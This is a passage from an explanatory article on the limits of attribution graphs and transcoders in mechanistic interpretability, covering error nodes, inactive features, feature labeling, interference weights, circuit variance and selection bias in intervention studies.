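Errors also occur on ordinary text, partly because even a dictionary with millions of features lacks features for many of the concepts a model represents. An error can also include part of a concept that does have a feature. Suppose an MLP writes 3 units along a "password" direction and 2 along a "scrambled spelling" direction. If the transcoder has a feature only for passwords and gives it a strength of 2.5, the error consists of 2 units of "scrambled spelling" and 0.5 units of "password". The graph draws this mixture as one unlabeled node. Its outgoing edges show which later features respond to it, which only hints at its content.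 A user could also subtract the error at one word in the original model and see whether the refusal weakens, which would locate the information but not identify it.

Error nodes also limit the repair for attention. Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features on "1945" to two apparent sources: features for 1945 as the end of the war, and features on the question's words about the end of the war. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so it is still unknown how the model matches the date to the question.

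Better transcoders have reduced the problem only gradually. Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs for Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 100 prompts. Letting the number of active features vary between layers, instead of fixing it for each, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008. The design with the second-highest replacement score had the largest reconstruction error. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its score to its larger number of active features, 452 per token instead of 360, which gives influence more paths around the error nodes. A better score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better reconstruction. Users also can't tell from an average over 100 prompts whether the errors on a particular prompt cover an unimportant detail or the step that decided the answer.

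### Features that stayed off

Third, attribution graphs leave out inactive features, including those that would have changed the answer if they had been active. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the study of Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Features for known people, or for questions with known answers, suppress the model's "can't answer" features. These stay off when a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so the model answers, but nothing suppresses them when the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

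Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +4 because the prompt is a question and −6 from features for a famous name. Its pre-activation is −2, so its activation is zero, and neither the feature nor the edges that suppressed it appear in the Jordan graph. The graph may show a path from "Jordan" to "basketball", and a reader may conclude that the model only needed to recall the sport. The reader would miss that the name also suppressed a refusal.

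Leaving out inactive features matters most when the model makes things up. To explain why it invented an answer about someone it has no information on, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. A graph of the invented answer would show only what promoted the words in it.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but finding one they don't suspect is much harder, because only about one in 128,000 of the features in Haiku's transcoder is active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts that differ in the respect the researcher wants to study. They compared prompts about known and unknown people, such as Jordan and Batkin, and examined the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they become candidates for explaining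 the answer about Jordan.

The choice of prompt pair determines what a researcher can find. "Jordan" is also a country and a river, so some features will differ between the two prompts for reasons unrelated to fame. Using many pairs of names and keeping the features that differ in most of them would filter these out. The comparison still can't reveal a feature that is off in both prompts, even if its absence is important. A difference between prompts is also only a correlation. Testing whether it affects the answer requires an intervention, such as switching on the "can't answer" features in the Jordan prompt to see whether the model declines.

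Ameisen and colleagues also suggest ablating active features one at a time and listing the inactive features that become active, which doesn't require a second prompt. In the example above, removing the famous-name features as a group would raise the pre-activation from −2 to 4 and activate the "can't answer" feature. But if two separate features each contribute −6, removing either one leaves the total at −2, so the "can't answer" feature stays inactive and the search misses it. Looking for features that are often active together wouldn't help either, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time.

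Paired prompts can also reveal suppression inside attention. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Haiku on 129 two-option questions, with and without a statement that the user intended harm. Accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1% when the statement was included. They attributed the drop to the QK circuits, where a "refusal" feature at the token attending to the options interacted with "harm detection" features and lowered attention to the correct option. Steering this one refusal feature negatively raised accuracy to 93%.

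That is better evidence than a single graph, because the edit worked across a set of questions and had to produce the right answer each time. It also suggests the model still had the correct answer available when it gave the wrong one. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. Since negative steering can do more than remove a feature, setting the feature to zero would be a cleaner test of how much of the drop the feature normally causes.

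## From one prompt and one label to a general claim

Edits like those on the Dallas prompt show how some features affect one answer to one prompt. People usually want to make a broader claim, which these experiments don't establish for two reasons. The features may represent something narrower or broader than "Texas" and still have the expected effect, and the model may use a different mechanism to answer the next question about a state capital.

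### A wrong label that passes the test

Addition should be an easy case for labeling features, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and researchers can check whether a feature is active on each one. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. For instance, they had taken the "_6 + _9" feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of what came next in those texts. Ten ordered pairs of final digits give a sum ending in 5, and this feature covers at most two of them.

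An intervention on 36 + 59 would not have caught the error:

| Test | If the feature means "6 + 9" | If it means "sum ends in 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress it on 36 + 59 | The last digit goes wrong | The last digit goes wrong |
| Amplify it on another sum | Answers ending in 5 become likelier | Answers ending in 5 become likelier |
| Run the model on 42 + 23 | The feature is off | The feature is on |
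| Suppress it on 42 + 23 | Nothing changes | The last digit goes wrong |

The first two tests depend on what the feature writes, which is the same under both labels. The labels differ only in what activates the feature, and a user can check that only by trying other sums. The third test doesn't require an intervention.

Ameisen and colleagues also struggled to tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or only appeared that way because those inputs were common in their data. They expect labels to be worse in areas such as refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

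### No single "say during" feature

A label can also be right about each example and still too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each feature was active on only some of them, and that features from larger transcoders tended to be more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, specific features take over cases from a general one, so a feature for U.S. cities might not be active on New York or Los Angeles. A user who ablated that feature on a prompt about New York would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent New York as a U.S. city.

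Supernodes hide the problem because the user can label any suitable group "say during", even if it shares few features with the group given that label on another prompt. Two successful experiments would then support the same claim about the model while testing different parts of it.

### Labeling features with probe prompts

The automatic labels that Birardi and Paulo tested in their state-capital swaps are based on how each feature responds to several prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probes, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Software then records where each feature peaks. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 responds weakly to the word "is". On a probe that ends in "the capital city", its response is about 17 times as strong and peaks on "the", just before "capital", so the method labels it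 "say capital". But on the probe "The capital city of Texas is Austin", it peaks just before "Austin", so "about to name a capital" may be a more accurate label.

For the Dallas prompt, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, which reached a completeness score of 0.83. A hand-labeled graph scored 0.70 with 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups contain about 22 times as many features, so they should cover more of the graph, and their higher score is weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

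The swaps are a better test, and they sometimes expose a bad label. In one case, the prompt asked for the founder of the company that makes Windows, and Birardi and Paulo amplified features labeled as the company Oculus. The model moved towards "Rift", Oculus's product, instead of "Palmer", the first name of its founder. They suggest that the "company" features stood for the product. That explanation came after the result, but the label implied a specific prediction, which failed.

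The probes deliberately resemble the original prompt in structure, so a label that holds on all of them may not hold on a different kind of sentence. Birardi and Paulo also tuned the sorting rules on pilot graphs and didn't measure how much the labels depend on the exact cutoffs.

### One sum and a rule for addition

An attribution graph records one run of the model. The graph for 36 + 59 contains the "_6 + _9" feature, and a graph for 42 + 23 would need a different feature. A reader can't determine from either graph alone whether the model stores separate results for pairs of digits or has a general method that the transcoder has split into several features.

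Ameisen and colleagues give a reason to expect some kind of lookup step. If a feature reads the two numbers $a$ and $b$ directly, its pre-activation is a sum of a part for each number and a constant, $p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A feature that is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs intermediate units that detect narrower cases, and a later unit can combine their outputs. The same limit applies to the model's own neurons.

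Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way models represent numbers across many prompts. They found, according to Ameisen and colleagues, directions that track a number's size and its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line for size combined with a circle for each cycle gives a shape like a helix. Addition could then work like turning the hands of a clock, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the "Clock" algorithm. On the cycle of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which stands for 5. On the cycle of 100, the same calculation gives 95. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only these parts of the representation, the model still did much of the task.

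The two accounts can both be true, because a lookup feature can read from the circles. Take

$$\cos(36^\circ (a-6)) + \cos(36^\circ (b-9))$$

This equals 2 when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, and it is never above 1.81 otherwise. With a threshold of 1.9, it is a "_6 + _9" feature. On this reading, the helix describes how the model stores numbers, and the lookup features describe how it combines them. Ameisen and colleagues likewise regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. However, no combination of cycles describes some important features well, such as those for numbers that start with 95. The researchers also concede that the transcoder may not divide the computation in the simplest way. Either account would be wrong as a complete description of the algorithm if it excluded the other.

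To get beyond single sums, Ameisen and colleagues took every feature that was active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and calculated the fixed connections among them. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". These connections are evidence for a general pattern, which a single graph could not provide. Calculating them was feasible because the domain is so small.

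### Reading the weights directly

A researcher could in principle read a model's general mechanisms from the fixed connections between features, also called virtual weights, without studying individual runs, but many of the largest weights are meaningless. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

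Some strong connections between features are interference weights, which arise because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so the features' directions must overlap. In 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06, but the best match among 4,096 random directions would be above 0.2. Two features can thus have a strong connection even if they are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem, because the graphs include only features that are active on the prompt.

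Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its matrices to get about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the correct prediction after "IN" is "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever that weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse.

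They scored each weight on its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss rises without it. The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from the same token, because other parts of the model override its effect. Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" to second place. The most effective weights overall were nearly always helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

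Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, far more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights had a positive average effect on performance. Turner and colleagues therefore doubt that a better filter would make the model readable, and think researchers need a better choice of units.

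### Attention heads outside the test sentences

Researchers can study a component on a broad sample of text instead of reading its weights. Luger and colleagues did this with attention heads that earlier research had linked to particular tasks. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Ablating the head during a line-width task could confirm the first role but would not reveal the other two.

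Even a correct description of one role can leave out the role's limits. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This cutoff had not been apparent from the attention patterns or the features behind individual scores.

The head that attends from a country's name to the one foreign city in a list did so very reliably in controlled sentences, but the pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's top examples weren't about places, and others contained places from only one region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word, so the tokens alone didn't explain the attention. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08,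 as the rule about foreign places predicts. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but well below the original. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

### A pattern across many graphs

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for regularities across graphs without labeling any features first. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and built an attribution graph of the replacement model for each step. From each pruned graph they calculated statistics such as the number of features, how influence was spread among them and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong.

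The table shows the probability that a wrong step gets a higher error score than a correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Classifier using graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| True/false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| School math word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

So graphs of wrong steps differ systematically from graphs of correct ones. The classifier's inputs also include the probability of the model's answer, but methods that used only output probabilities did much worse. The result for word problems is still too weak for practical use, because catching 95% of the errors would also flag about 80% of the correct steps.

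Zhao and colleagues found that the signs of an error were highly specific to the type of task, so a pattern learned from thousands of arithmetic graphs supports claims only about arithmetic, not reasoning in general. They also corrected some faulty steps by changing individual transcoder features, which is some evidence that the patterns identify causes of the errors.

### How much circuits vary

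Researchers usually describe a mechanism for a whole task by averaging each connection's importance over many prompts and keeping the connections that score highest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the resulting circuits are. Even when they measured the exact effect of patching a connection in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With fast gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

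The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 have an overlap of 0.33. Redrawing the prompts at random from the same dataset 100 times gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average of 0.80.

The search settings also affected which circuit was found. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the "greater than" task in a small Llama model. Six gave circuits of nearly equal quality, each disagreeing with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. One of these six served as the reference, and its overlap with the other five ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. On the John-and-Mary task the lowest overlap was 0.07, but those circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is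 less surprising.

Wu and colleagues studied the same kinds of variance in 2026 and found a much larger effect of wording. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. This result may differ from the 0.80 for paraphrases because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which can blend several circuits into one. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs when Wu and colleagues patched it on another.

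Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. Their evidence comes from simple tasks and mostly small models, so this is still a conjecture. Gao and colleagues presented the circuits in their weight-sparse models as global rather than tied to single examples, but when Wu and colleagues tested those models, the circuits still differed between prompt templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same neurons for more purposes.

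Researchers can reduce some of the variance by changing the scoring method. A common method multiplies a connection's total change in activation between two prompts by the average gradient along the path between them. Suppose the activation jumps from 0 to 1 in the first of ten steps and then stays there, and the output rises by 1 during the jump but then stops responding to the activation. The gradient is 1 at the start and 0 at the other nine points, so the average method gives the connection a score of 0.1. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change during that step and add the results, which gives the correct score of 1. With their method, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as with the average method, and often more.

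Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Both studies concern connections between attention heads and MLPs, not transcoder features. But anyone who combines attribution graphs from several prompts also has to average scores and choose a cutoff.

### Picking the best result

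Because effects vary between prompts, it is risky to choose a feature by its effect on one prompt and then report that same measurement. Suppose 100 features each lower the answer's logit by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts, about the ratio that Méloux and colleagues measured for connections. On a single prompt, the strongest of the 100 would typically lower the logit by about 2.25. On the next prompt, the same feature would typically lower it by about 1. The first measurement was accurate, but the user picked the feature partly because its effect happened to be unusually large on that prompt.

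Birardi and Paulo report enough detail to show how much a search can add. They tried to swap one state's capital for another's in 2,450 pairs:

| What the researchers could choose | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing: city, state and capital features together, at one strength | 31.5% |
| The best combination of features for all pairs | 43.6% |
| The best of seven combinations for each pair | 69.8% |
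| The best combination and strength for each pair | 72.8% |

The last figure shows whether some edit of this kind works. The first two rows are a better guide to how often an edit will work on a new pair. With the same search, random features succeeded in only 0.7% of pairs. On Birardi and Paulo's questions about company founders, however, searching over strengths raised the success rate of random features from 1.5% to 7.6%, so a comparison with random features that had no such search would have made the labeled ones look better than they are. The criterion was also generous, since a swap counted as a success if the first token of the new answer appeared anywhere in the generated text.

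The same problem arose in neuroscience when researchers scanned a dead salmon. Their analysis seemed to show active regions in the fish until they corrected for the number of places they had tested (*Go Figure*, 2025). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. A browser user can do something similar by choosing a label that should fail, such as "Ohio" on the Dallas prompt, and searching just as hard for evidence to support it.

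The other remedy is to choose the features and strength on some prompts and test them on others. In Birardi and Paulo's data, the combination that worked for a target state often worked from many different starting states. A user could therefore pick the combination for "Austin" using 20 starting states, keep it fixed, and report its success rate on the remaining 29.
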